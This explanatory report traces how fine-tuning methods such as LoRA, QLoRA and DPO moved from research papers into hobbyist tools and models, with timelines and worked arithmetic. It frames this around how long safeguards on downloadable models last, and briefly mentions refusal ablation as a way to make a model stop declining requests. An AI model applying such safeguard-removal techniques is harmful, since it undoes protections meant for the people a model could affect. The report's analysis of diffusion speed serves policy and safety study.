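# How fast post-training methods travel from research paper to hobbyist practice

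## What has to happen before a hobbyist can use a research method?

Post-training is everything a developer does to shape a language model's behavior after its first large training run. In that first run, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, and may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

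Training changes a model's parameters, or weights, which are a long list of numbers. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The usual definition of open-source AI also requires an account of the training data, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind that definition, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that people without such materials may be unable to audit or adapt a model fully. Hobbyists can still fine-tune a model without the original training data, because fine-tuning needs only the weights and some new examples.

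A safeguard is any feature of a model meant to limit harmful use. A developer can train a model to refuse requests, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or try to remove what it learned from such material. A company that runs a model on its own machines can also add filters and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A downloaded copy keeps only the protections built into its weights, and whoever has the weights can alter those protections. For example, refusal ablation (often called "abliteration") changes a model's weights so that it stops declining requests. How long safeguards on downloadable models last therefore depends partly on how fast techniques for changing models spread from research papers to hobbyists.

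A hobbyist here means someone outside a laboratory with one consumer graphics card or some rented computing time. Graphics cards do the arithmetic of language models quickly, but their memory is usually the tightest limit, commonly between 8 and 32 gigabytes on consumer cards. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 14 gigabytes before it generates any text. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Training takes more memory than running, because the computer must also store a correction for each parameter being trained and, with the usual algorithms, running averages of past corrections. Renting computing time avoids the memory limit of a consumer card and costs from a few dollars to a few hundred, depending on the job.

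### The milestones

A method reaches hobbyists through a series of dated milestones: a public description, the authors' code, support in a library, a tutorial, a first well-known model, routine uploads and an automated tool. Each milestone reduces the work left to the user.

The public description of a method is usually a preprint, a paper that researchers post before peer review, though sometimes it is a forum post. Someone who wants to use the method must still turn equations into a program, guess any settings the description omits and find the hardware. The amount of work varies greatly between methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that laboratories used to train early chat assistants, is among the more laborious. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), an account of the post-training library TRL by its maintainers, lists the parts: the model in training,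 a reference copy of it, a separately trained reward model that scores answers, a supply of fresh answers sampled from the model, and a loop that joins them all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, works from pairs of better and worse answers and needs neither the reward model nor the sampling loop, so a programmer working only from the DPO paper had far less to build.

Once a method's code is released, hobbyists no longer have to derive anything or worry that they have misread an equation. But research code tends to fit the machines and data of the group that wrote it, and often nobody maintains it after publication. A hobbyist who programs well can adapt it, while others will probably wait for a version that is easier to use.

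A hobbyist can skip most of the programming once a method is in a library, which is a maintained collection of code that other programs can call. In TRL, each method has a "trainer", a ready-made component that takes a model and a dataset, and someone who has run one trainer can run another with modest changes. A library can also lower the hardware requirement. TRL runs on a single graphics card with standard software. Its maintainers rate several competing libraries as harder to set up because those need software for coordinating many machines or a separate server to generate text. The maintainers are comparing their own product with its rivals, and they acknowledge that some of the ratings are judgements.

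The user still has to choose settings: how large each correction to the weights should be, how many examples to process at once and when to stop. A bad choice can spoil a run without producing an error message. Tutorials provide values that worked for somebody, and users need them even when a library is mature. In March 2026 TRL's maintainers wrote that training is "still too often driven by vibes". They plan to build in warnings, such as a suggestion to process more examples at once when two thirds of the card's memory is unused.

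New methods appear steadily, and hobbyists have no easy way to tell which ones are worth the effort. When a method produces its first well-known, well-liked model, hobbyists have a reason to try it, and the model's makers often publish a dataset and settings to copy.

Once people routinely upload trained models, most users do not need to train one themselves. They need only enough hardware to run it. Repackaged copies, compressed or converted to run on home computers, lower the hardware requirement further. Volunteers and small groups produce most of these copies. Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into one popular home-computer format, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of Hugging Face's figures.

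An automated tool chooses the settings and lets the user run the method with a command or from a menu. The user then needs no mathematics and almost no programming, only a large enough machine.

Methods do not always reach these milestones in this order. A team may release a strong model on the same day as the paper, or a library may add a method years before anyone makes a popular model with it. Several factors can also contribute to adoption at once. AI World (2025), a project that tracks open models, connects the surge in new models from 2024 onwards with easier tools, wider expertise and the spread of small fine-tuned models, which more people could afford to make. This is a correlation, and the smaller models might have produced much of the surge without any new tools.

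### Libraries, tools and hosting sites

Hobbyists rarely work with a research method directly. They use it through several layers of software, and most of that use depends on a few projects.

TRL and PEFT, both from the company Hugging Face, are the training libraries. TRL contains the post-training methods. PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) contains ways to train a small number of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. The best known of these, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a large part of why one graphics card can be enough. A user can run DPO from TRL on a LoRA adapter from PEFT, which takes much less memory than running DPO on the whole model.

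Axolotl and Unsloth both use TRL's trainers directly. Axolotl lets the user describe a training run in a settings file instead of writing a program, and Unsloth replaces slow or memory-intensive parts of the computation with more efficient code. Hugging Face reports that renaming an option or changing a default in TRL immediately caused problems in the tools built on it. Once TRL has a working trainer for a new method, the developers of these tools can offer the method without writing it themselves, though they still decide whether to do so. Even LLaMA-Factory, which TRL's maintainers list as a competitor, gets its versions of DPO and PPO from TRL.

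The date when TRL adds support for a method is useful to record because several other tools could then add it with little extra work. The TRL maintainers' judgement matters for the same reason. They add methods to an experimental part of the library first and promote only some to the stable part, so a method can have two dates for library support.

The main hosting site is the Hugging Face Hub, where hobbyists find base models and datasets and usually publish their finished models. The training library TRL can upload a model to the Hub as part of the training run, so publishing takes almost no extra work. TRL's maintainers say several rival libraries lack this feature.

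The layers overlap, since a toolmaker can also publish models. Unsloth, for example, uploads compressed copies of models and copies prepared for fine-tuning, so its users can start from a file that already suits its tool. Unsloth ranks third among the sources of derivatives (models made from other models) on the Hub, according to a summer 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

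Hobbyists can also use a rented service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, which runs open-weight models on its own computers while the customer supplies the data and training instructions. The customer doesn't need a graphics card, but depends on the company for the choice of models and for permission to train them.

### Two lags, and where the clock starts

Method lag is the time from a method's first public description to a stated milestone. Per-model lag is the time from a model's release to the first public copy altered by an already known method.

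A method can take much longer to reach hobbyists than they then need to apply it to a new model. The first delay, the method lag, happens once, while somebody works out the mathematics and writes the tools. After that, the work for each new model may be small. Even if a method took two years to reach hobbyists, they can use it to produce an altered copy of the next model within days, so a forecast for that model based on the two years would be badly wrong. The second delay is measured separately from each model's release, and releases are frequent. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a compilation of Hub data, lists fifteen notable releases in the 29 days to 14 July 2026, covering speech and other media as well as text.

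Both lags depend on which dates are used to measure them. For example, a hypothetical method might appear in a forum post on 1 March, in a preprint on 1 May and as released code on 15 June. A library might then support it on 1 July, and the first well-known model to use it might appear on 1 October.

| Clock starts at | Days to library support | Days to first well-known model |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, 1 March | 122 | 214 |
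| Preprint, 1 May | 61 | 153 |
| Authors' code, 15 June | 16 | 108 |

The same history gives a lag of about two weeks if measured from the code to the library, or seven months if measured from the forum post to the well-known model. Both measurements use true dates, so a writer can make research seem to spread alarmingly fast or reassuringly slowly by choosing between them.

PPO is a real example of the same difficulty. TRL's maintainers credit it to two papers, one from 2017 that introduced the algorithm for reinforcement learning in general and one from 2019 that applied it to language models. TRL began as a library for PPO, and its first code is more than six years older than the March 2026 release, so the lag was at most a little over three years from the first paper and at most fifteen months from the second. The 2019 paper seems the fairer start for a question about language models,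 because before it a hobbyist would have had to work out how to apply PPO to them as well as write the program. Someone interested in how long ideas lie unused could reasonably start from the 2017 paper instead.

Per-model lag is also hard to measure. A company may announce a model on one day and upload the weights on another. The first altered copy may not work, and the first one that works may be too large for a home computer until someone repackages it. People who alter a model privately leave no date, so the lag to the first public copy is an upper limit on how long the model went unaltered. If no altered copy has appeared by the day someone checks, the lag is unknown, not infinite, and a model released last week should not count the same as one that has resisted alteration for a year.

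How much a lag matters also depends on how long people stay interested in a model. Hugging Face's spring report on open-source AI (2026) cites research by Choksi and colleagues in which engagement with open models peaked almost immediately after release and lasted about six weeks on average. An altered copy released on the third day is available for most of that period, but after three months many users may have moved on to a newer model.

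### How large the community is, and what an upload proves

In the same spring report, Hugging Face said it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and that both counts had nearly doubled. theCUBE Research reported in *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* that the number of public model repositories (the folders in which the Hub keeps each model's files) rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that the number had passed 3 million by the start of December.

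Few of those 13 million users are hobbyists who fine-tune language models. The total includes companies, students and people who work on images, speech or robots, and more than 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts. TRL's maintainers say Unsloth and Axolotl together have "thousands of users". That estimate is imprecise and may well be too low, but it suggests that only a small fraction of the people who download models train them.

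Models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% of downloads on the Hugging Face Hub before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Hugging Face takes these figures from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Hub's complete download history. The spring report credits the growth to individuals and small collectives that compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' models. Unaffiliated developers aren't necessarily hobbyists, since a professional can keep an account that names no employer.

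Most models uploaded to the Hub find hardly any audience. By the spring report's count, about half had fewer than 200 downloads in total. That agrees with *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which excluded models below 200 downloads and kept 851,000 of 1.88 million. Hugging Face's summer report put the share below 200 at 85.6%, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That conflicts with the earlier figures. It would mean that only about 426,000 of 2.96 million models had reached 200 downloads, half as many as a year earlier, even though a model's lifetime total cannot fall. Mass deletion could explain the drop, but a different way of counting downloads is more likely.

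Downloads are extremely concentrated in a small number of models, but the sources disagree on how many. The spring report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. Longpre and colleagues give exactly the same share for a group of 2,875 models, which they assembled by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. The match suggests that the spring report shortened the description of this group, so the larger number is probably right. Even 2,875 models are less than 0.2% of those on the Hub.

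Counts of derivatives depend just as much on definitions. For Qwen alone, the spring report gave more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. The summer figure was 151,448. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000.

Downloads are a better sign of use than uploads, but still an imperfect one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user per model per day, which removes some repeated automatic requests but not all. The researchers found that vLLM, a program for running models, automatically fetched one small old model during its own software tests, which made the model look popular although hardly anyone was using it. They treat downloads as a rough measure of attention and reuse, and do not claim to measure deployment. Downloads can also understate use, because a person may download a model once and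 run it every day for a year, or pass it to friends on a disk.

Uploading has become easier than any of these steps. A training script can publish its result automatically, and the user running it may be an AI agent. According to 凤凰网's account of the fall report, AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub in September 2026. Many uploads must be experiments that their makers never opened again.

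A single uploaded model that works is enough to show that someone outside the original laboratory could apply a method by a certain date. For a safeguard, that may be the date that matters, since anyone can download the model afterwards. But one upload is weak evidence that hobbyists in general had adopted the method, and a thousand uploads from a handful of accounts are not much stronger.

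## Why did LoRA take more than a year to reach hobbyists?

The LoRA paper appeared in June 2021, with code, but the first well-known version for home hardware dates from December 2022. For most of those eighteen months, there was probably no open-weight model that many hobbyists wanted to adapt. That explains the delay better than software or awareness, though both explain some of it.

### How LoRA works

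Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by several of these matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, proposed leaving the original matrix W fixed and training two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W.

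The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. It limits how complicated the change can be, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same r rows of A. The user also picks the constant α, which sets the strength of the change. Dividing α by r makes it easier to try a different rank without readjusting the other settings. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before.

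A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 0.39% as many as the full matrix holds.

Hu and colleagues expected such a small change to be enough because earlier research had suggested that adapting a model to a task alters its weights in only a few independent ways. In GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide, they found a rank of one or two could be enough. In their tests on eight language tasks, RoBERTa, a small language model, averaged 87.2 with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million parameters, and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, which trained all 125 million.

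Other methods already trained few parameters, but they had drawbacks when the model was in use. Adapter layers, for example, add steps that the computer must run in sequence. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21% to 30% when GPT-2 handled one short text at a time, which is how a person at home uses a model. With LoRA, the user can add BA to W after training, and the model runs at its original speed.

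LoRA saves memory on the corrections and running averages that training has to store. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores three of these numbers for each parameter it trains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that LoRA needs them only for A and B. For the matrix above, that means storing about 197,000 numbers, compared with 50 million in full fine-tuning.

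LoRA still needs the original weights in memory, because every calculation uses them. For GPT-3, it reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of the model itself at two bytes per parameter. It reduced storage far more, shrinking the file that holds the trained part by a factor of about 10,000, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the original model they share, instead of 35 terabytes. For hobbyists, the small files mattered at least as much as the memory savings.

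### From preprint to home use

| Date | Milestone | Days since preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2021 | Preprint | 0 |
| 18 June 2021 | Authors' code repository | 1 |
| 8 December 2022 | Simo Ryu's version for Stable Diffusion | 539 |
| 29 January 2023 | Support in Hugging Face's image library (latest possible date) | 591 |
| 10 February 2023 | Announcement of the PEFT library | 603 |
| 13 March 2023 | Alpaca-LoRA | 634 |

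Hu and colleagues may have made their repository public later than the creation date listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The notes to their package mention an initial release, which they archived under the date 15 September 2021. Even if the code only became public then, it was available within 90 days of the preprint.

The programmer Simo Ryu adapted LoRA to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text. Ecosyste.ms dates his repository to 8 December 2022, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* credits him as the first to try this. Ryu's profile listed an AI company as his employer, so he was not a typical hobbyist, but his program ran on hobbyists' machines.

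At first, Ryu's program took some skill to use. His notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *lora* page, still list making it friendlier to non-programmers as a remaining task. Two days after creating the repository, he announced a way to convert the results for a popular graphical interface. He also warned users about the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights. People who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion were used to a value of about 0.000001. Ryu found that LoRA learned nothing at that setting and needed a rate about a hundred times higher. Without the warning, a newcomer could easily have concluded that LoRA didn't work.

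On 29 January 2023 Ryu noted that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, now officially supported LoRA. Hugging Face may have added that support a few days earlier, so 591 days is an upper limit on the time since the LoRA paper. Synced, a news site on AI research, reported that Hugging Face's team had worked with Ryu on a general version.

Hugging Face announced PEFT, its library for LoRA and similar methods, on 10 February, but work on it had apparently begun before LoRA's success with images. *PEFT*, an entry in a software directory, says Hugging Face opened the code on 25 November 2022, thirteen days before Ryu created his repository.

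Alpaca-LoRA brought the method to hobbyists' language models. It used LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, to try to reproduce Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The commit history of *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) starts on the afternoon of 13 March 2023, and an entry about 25 hours later reads "Ready to go". According to the project's notes, a training run would take under five hours on a consumer graphics card.

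### Were hobbyists waiting for a model?

Neither of the models that made LoRA popular existed when the preprint came out. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers, but copies spread online in the first days of March. The lags are much shorter when measured from those dates.

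| Clock starts at | LoRA version | Days |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA preprint | Ryu's, for Stable Diffusion | 539 |
| Release of Stable Diffusion | Ryu's, for Stable Diffusion | 108 |
| LoRA preprint | Alpaca-LoRA | 634 |
| Announcement of LLaMA | Alpaca-LoRA | 17 |
| Spread of LLaMA's weights | Alpaca-LoRA | about 10 |

By this count, Ryu's version came 539 days after the LoRA paper, but Stable Diffusion wasn't available to adapt for the first 431 of them. Alpaca-LoRA came 634 days after the paper, and hobbyists could get LLaMA for only about the last ten.

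Any later starting date would shorten the lag, so the smaller numbers alone are weak evidence. It is also easy to pick these two models in hindsight, knowing that LoRA took off with them. In both cases, though, LoRA had been available for more than a year, and somebody applied it within weeks or a few months of a popular model's arrival. This is better evidence because it happened twice, with different people and different kinds of model.

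The strongest evidence against this explanation is that hobbyists could download language models throughout the delay. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-J in the same month as the LoRA preprint. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, which take up 12 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the largest consumer graphics cards of the time had 24 gigabytes of memory. A skilled hobbyist could probably have trained a LoRA adapter for it in 2021. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, in early 2022, but neither model led to nearly as many adapters as LLaMA did.

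Hobbyists must therefore have been waiting for a model worth adapting. This explanation would be circular if the only sign of a model's worth were that people adapted it, but there is some independent evidence of LLaMA's quality. Alpaca-LoRA's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describe its 7-billion-parameter version as similar in quality to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold access to at the time. The comparison was generous and based on a handful of sample answers. Alpaca-LoRA's answer to a question about the king of France in 2019 named Emmanuel Macron, while text-davinci-003's answer at least mentioned that France is a republic. Still, a free model that could plausibly be compared with a commercial one was new to most hobbyists, and they responded quickly. The project's list of adapters eventually reached 38, in more than a dozen languages, including Thai, Polish and Ukrainian.

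Alpaca-LoRA also needed training data. Stanford published Alpaca, with the examples used to train it, on 13 March 2023, and the first Alpaca-LoRA commit, made the same day, includes a file of those examples. The lag was less than a day after the last thing Alpaca-LoRA needed became available.

For images, LoRA reached hobbyists 108 days after Stable Diffusion's release. They at first used other methods, including DreamBooth and textual inversion, which came from papers of August 2022 and teach a model a new subject or style from a few pictures. DreamBooth worked well but produced a complete new copy of the model each time. Textual inversion produced tiny files, but Ryu judged its images worse than those of a fully fine-tuned model. Ryu said people wanted to try models others had made but found them too large to download. His own LoRA files were between 1 and 6 megabytes. The size problem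 could arise only after many people had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and begun to swap the results, so some delay after the model's release was almost inevitable.

### Missing software, hardware or awareness

Lack of library support cannot have been decisive for images, because Ryu released his version before any library supported LoRA for them. He used Diffusers to load and run Stable Diffusion, but his list of required software doesn't include Hu and colleagues' package, so he seems to have written the LoRA part himself. Hugging Face added official support up to 52 days later, when demand was already clear, and this made LoRA available to many more people.

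The evidence on language models is less clear. Hugging Face announced PEFT 31 days before Alpaca-LoRA appeared, and Alpaca-LoRA's training program is, by its own description, a straightforward application of PEFT to LLaMA. Without PEFT, its author could have used the 2021 package, which included worked examples for GPT-2, RoBERTa and DeBERTa but required the user to replace parts of the model by hand. The extra work might have taken an able programmer a few days. It would have deterred many of the people who followed, and there might have been far fewer than the 38 adapters.

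Early users of Alpaca-LoRA wanted the model enough to put up with unfinished software. Hugging Face's main library did not yet support LLaMA. According to the first notes to Alpaca-LoRA, users should be ready to make their own modified copy of the library with another programmer's unfinished LLaMA code.

Hardware limits are a weak explanation for the delay in image generation. According to Hugging Face's documentation, LoRA training for Stable Diffusion ran on an RTX 2080 Ti, which has 11 gigabytes of memory, or an RTX 3080. Both consumer cards were on sale before the LoRA preprint, so many hobbyists already owned a suitable card in 2021 but had no image model like Stable Diffusion to run on it.

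Memory was a more serious obstacle for language models, since LoRA keeps the whole original model in memory. LLaMA's smallest version takes up about 14 gigabytes uncompressed, which leaves almost nothing free on a 16-gigabyte card. In August 2022, 426 days after the LoRA preprint, Hugging Face described a way to load models at one byte per parameter. Alpaca-LoRA needed this method to run on most consumer cards, so LoRA for language models could hardly have reached ordinary hobbyists earlier. Alpaca-LoRA followed 208 days later, and for most of that time the software was ready but LLaMA was not yet available.

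The effect of low awareness is harder to judge, because people rarely record when they first heard of a method. The LoRA paper was about language models, and its main example was GPT-3, which nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could download. Image hobbyists had little reason to read it. Ryu's notes introduce LoRA as a method language researchers had developed that happened to solve a problem image users now had. Part of the 108 days may be the time it took someone familiar with both fields to make the connection. But awareness also depends partly on the supply of models, since many more people look for fine-tuning methods when they have a model they want to change.

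### QLoRA reached a library at once

QLoRA reached hobbyists without a comparable delay. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) reduced LoRA's memory use further by compressing the model's frozen weights to four bits each. During training, the program temporarily expands the weights in each part of the model to 16 bits for calculations. Gradients pass through the compressed model but update only the LoRA matrices.

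The compression format has finer steps near zero, where a model's weights are most common, so it wastes little of its limited precision. QLoRA also compresses the scaling constants that the format needs, which saves about 0.4 more bits per parameter, or about 3 gigabytes on a model with 65 billion parameters. A model that size takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits, but QLoRA could fine-tune it on a single 48-gigabyte card.

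A 48-gigabyte card is professional equipment. Hugging Face's *Making LLMs even more accessible with bitsandbytes, 4-bit quantization and QLoRA* gives a limit more relevant to hobbyists, 33 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte card. Hugging Face also tested LLaMA on a 16-gigabyte card. At one byte per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter version could train on texts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) but ran out of memory at 1,024, and the 13-billion-parameter version did not fit. With four-bit weights and other memory-saving options, both versions could train on texts of 1,024 tokens.

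In a post on 24 May 2023, Hugging Face described QLoRA as a method "introduced today". Library support therefore arrived on the same day, or perhaps a day later, allowing for time zones. The post linked to example notebooks that ran on free cloud hardware, and the researchers released their code and a family of chat models called Guanaco. QLoRA's public description, original code, library support, tutorial and first well-known model therefore appeared almost together.

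The support was not quite finished, and users had to install development versions of three Hugging Face libraries. The changelog for *QLoRA*, the code repository from the University of Washington's UW NLP group, which developed the method, lists a fix on 18 July for a fault that appeared when users added new words to a model's vocabulary. Meta released Llama 2 the same day, and the group added an example for it on 19 July.

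QLoRA reached hobbyists quickly partly because its researchers and the maintainers of Hugging Face's library prepared the release together, which meant nobody else had to find the paper and work out how to program the method. Tim Dettmers, one of the researchers, had written bitsandbytes, the compression software that QLoRA uses, and Hugging Face had already built an earlier version of it into the library in 2022.

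The comparison with LoRA still overstates the effect of cooperation. QLoRA extended LoRA and came out in May 2023, when PEFT already existed, LLaMA was circulating widely and thousands of people were looking for a way to train its larger versions. Similar cooperation in June 2021 would have put LoRA into a library more than a year earlier, but probably wouldn't have made it popular with hobbyists before Stable Diffusion.

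### Variants of LoRA still need someone to adapt them

A method can be slow to reach hobbyists even when its base model is popular. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Text-to-Image Customization*, write that researchers' new methods are "not always seamlessly integrated into the existing ecosystem" of Stable Diffusion. They built LyCORIS, a library that collects variants of LoRA and makes them work with the programs hobbyists already use. They had an obvious interest in describing a gap that their own library would fill, but LoRA itself had the same problem when Hugging Face added it to Diffusers using a different file format from Ryu's.

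A LoRA variant needs training code, and the program that makes the images must also read its files and rebuild the change to the weights. LoHa, one of the variants in LyCORIS, multiplies two LoRA-style products entry by entry. If each product has rank r, the result can have a rank of up to r², whereas ordinary LoRA with the same number of trained parameters reaches only 2r. At r = 8, the limits are 64 and 16, so LoHa can represent a more complicated change in a file of the same size. The idea comes from FedPara, a technique for training one model across many separate machines. Another variant, LoKr, extends a method for language models. Somebody had to notice that each would be useful for images, rewrite it for a different kind of network and persuade the makers of image programs to support it.

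Hobbyists also can't easily tell whether a LoRA variant is worth the effort. To compare LoRA, LoHa, LoKr and full fine-tuning, Yeh and colleagues tested 26 combinations of method and settings. They trained each combination three times and saved three versions per run, which gave 234 models. They then generated 14,900 images from each model. No hobbyist would do this before choosing a method. Most will use whatever their software offers first, which favours LoRA even where a later variant might do better.

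Once LyCORIS existed, further methods could arrive more quickly. Yeh and colleagues added three more to it, including DoRA (2024), between submitting their paper and preparing the final version.

### LoRA in 2025 and 2026

LoRA is still a standard way to fine-tune a model at home. Hugging Face's 2026 documentation for image models, *LoRA*, describes it as popular and lightweight. It gives a typical file size of a few hundred megabytes, whereas the first example in the January 2023 documentation was 3 megabytes. Larger models and higher ranks probably account for most of the growth. For language models, hobbyists also combine LoRA with other methods, such as DPO. Hugging Face is still actively developing its PEFT library more than three years after announcing it, and the *PEFT* documentation is at version 0.19.0.

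In *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, a guide to choosing among LoRA and related methods, Hugging Face now advises people to try putting a few examples in the prompt before they fine-tune a model. The guide also warns that training fewer parameters is not guaranteed to match the quality of full fine-tuning. As base models improve, more hobbyists may find that a prompt is enough.

*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a rising number of good public LoRA files on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site where people share image models. A hobbyist can often download one instead of training it. Counting these files would understate how much people use LoRA, because a model looks like an ordinary fine-tuned model if someone adds the LoRA update BA to the original weights W before uploading it.

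## Why did DPO reach a library in about two months but well-known models only in autumn?

DPO was easy to program, and the training library TRL supported it 65 days after the preprint of 29 May 2023. The first well-known model to use it, Zephyr-beta, came out only in October, and a 70-billion-parameter model followed in November. The most likely reason for the delay is that people did not yet have good settings and data for DPO. A strong new base model also helped, and the published evidence does not fully separate these causes.

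### What DPO replaced

The usual way to train a model on people's preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.

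Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. The probability is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a 1-point lead for A gives 73%.

The last stage uses reinforcement learning, usually PPO, to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for text similar to the reward model's training data.

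Few people outside the large laboratories could make RLHF work. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his post-training course that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF openly, and most open chat models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, also reports trouble with a public dialogue model trained with PPO. The paper found no prompt or sampling setting at which that model beat the base model.

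### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the usual assumptions, the reward follows from the language model's own probabilities, so DPO doesn't need a reward model.

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, r(x, y) for its reward and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives that answer. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. RLHF looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible, on average over the prompts and the answers π writes:

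r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model, and a larger β makes the penalty stricter. Its average over answers is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

The first step is to find the best model for a given reward. Dividing the expression by −β turns the task into making the average of the following as small as possible:

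log[π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β))]

The bottom of the fraction is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with high rewards. These scaled values do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum over all possible answers, Z(x), fixes that, and it doesn't affect which π is best because Z(x) does not depend on π. The task is now to minimise a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model, π′, is therefore

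π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For example, the reference model might give two answers the same probability. If β is 0.1 and one answer earns 0.3 more reward, the best model makes that answer e³ (about 20) times as likely as the other.

Nobody can use this formula directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. The second step is to take logarithms and rearrange, which gives the reward in terms of the model:

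r(x, y) = β log[π′(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The third step is to put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Call log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] the log-ratio of an answer. Training then adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

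−log σ(β × (log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. Training has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The model's implied probability that people prefer the chosen answer is σ(0.3), or about 0.57, and the loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.55. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

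Each pair affects training in proportion to how wrong the model is about it. In the example, the pair's weight is σ(−0.3), or 0.43. If the log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could ruin a model, and one model trained without it summarized a forum post almost entirely with the word "when".

The loss also has a weakness because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, although in the first case the chosen answer has become less likely than before. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the current documentation for DPO in TRL, training usually works more by making rejected answers less likely than by making chosen ones more likely.

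### From preprint to well-known models

| Date | Milestone | Days since preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2023 | Preprint | 0 |
| 2 August 2023 | Support in TRL, version 0.5.0 | 65 |
| August 2023 | Hugging Face's tutorial for Llama 2 | 94 at most |
| 30 August 2023 | Argilla's tutorial | 93 |
| 25 October 2023 (latest possible date) | Zephyr-beta | 149 |
| 20 November 2023 (latest possible date) | Tülu 2 with DPO, 70 billion parameters | 175 |

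The date for TRL comes from CERN's copy of the Python package index. The release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, credit the DPO trainer to Kashif Rasul and list four follow-up changes to it. Rasul's proposal has the lowest number of any change in the release, and GitHub numbers proposals in the order people open them, so he had probably begun well before August.

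Adding DPO to TRL took little new code. In *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects newsletter post from about November 2023, Lambert estimated that the loss took four to six extra lines in existing training software, plus some changes to logging. The maintainers also built on the original code by Eric Mitchell and DPO's other inventors, according to TRL's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

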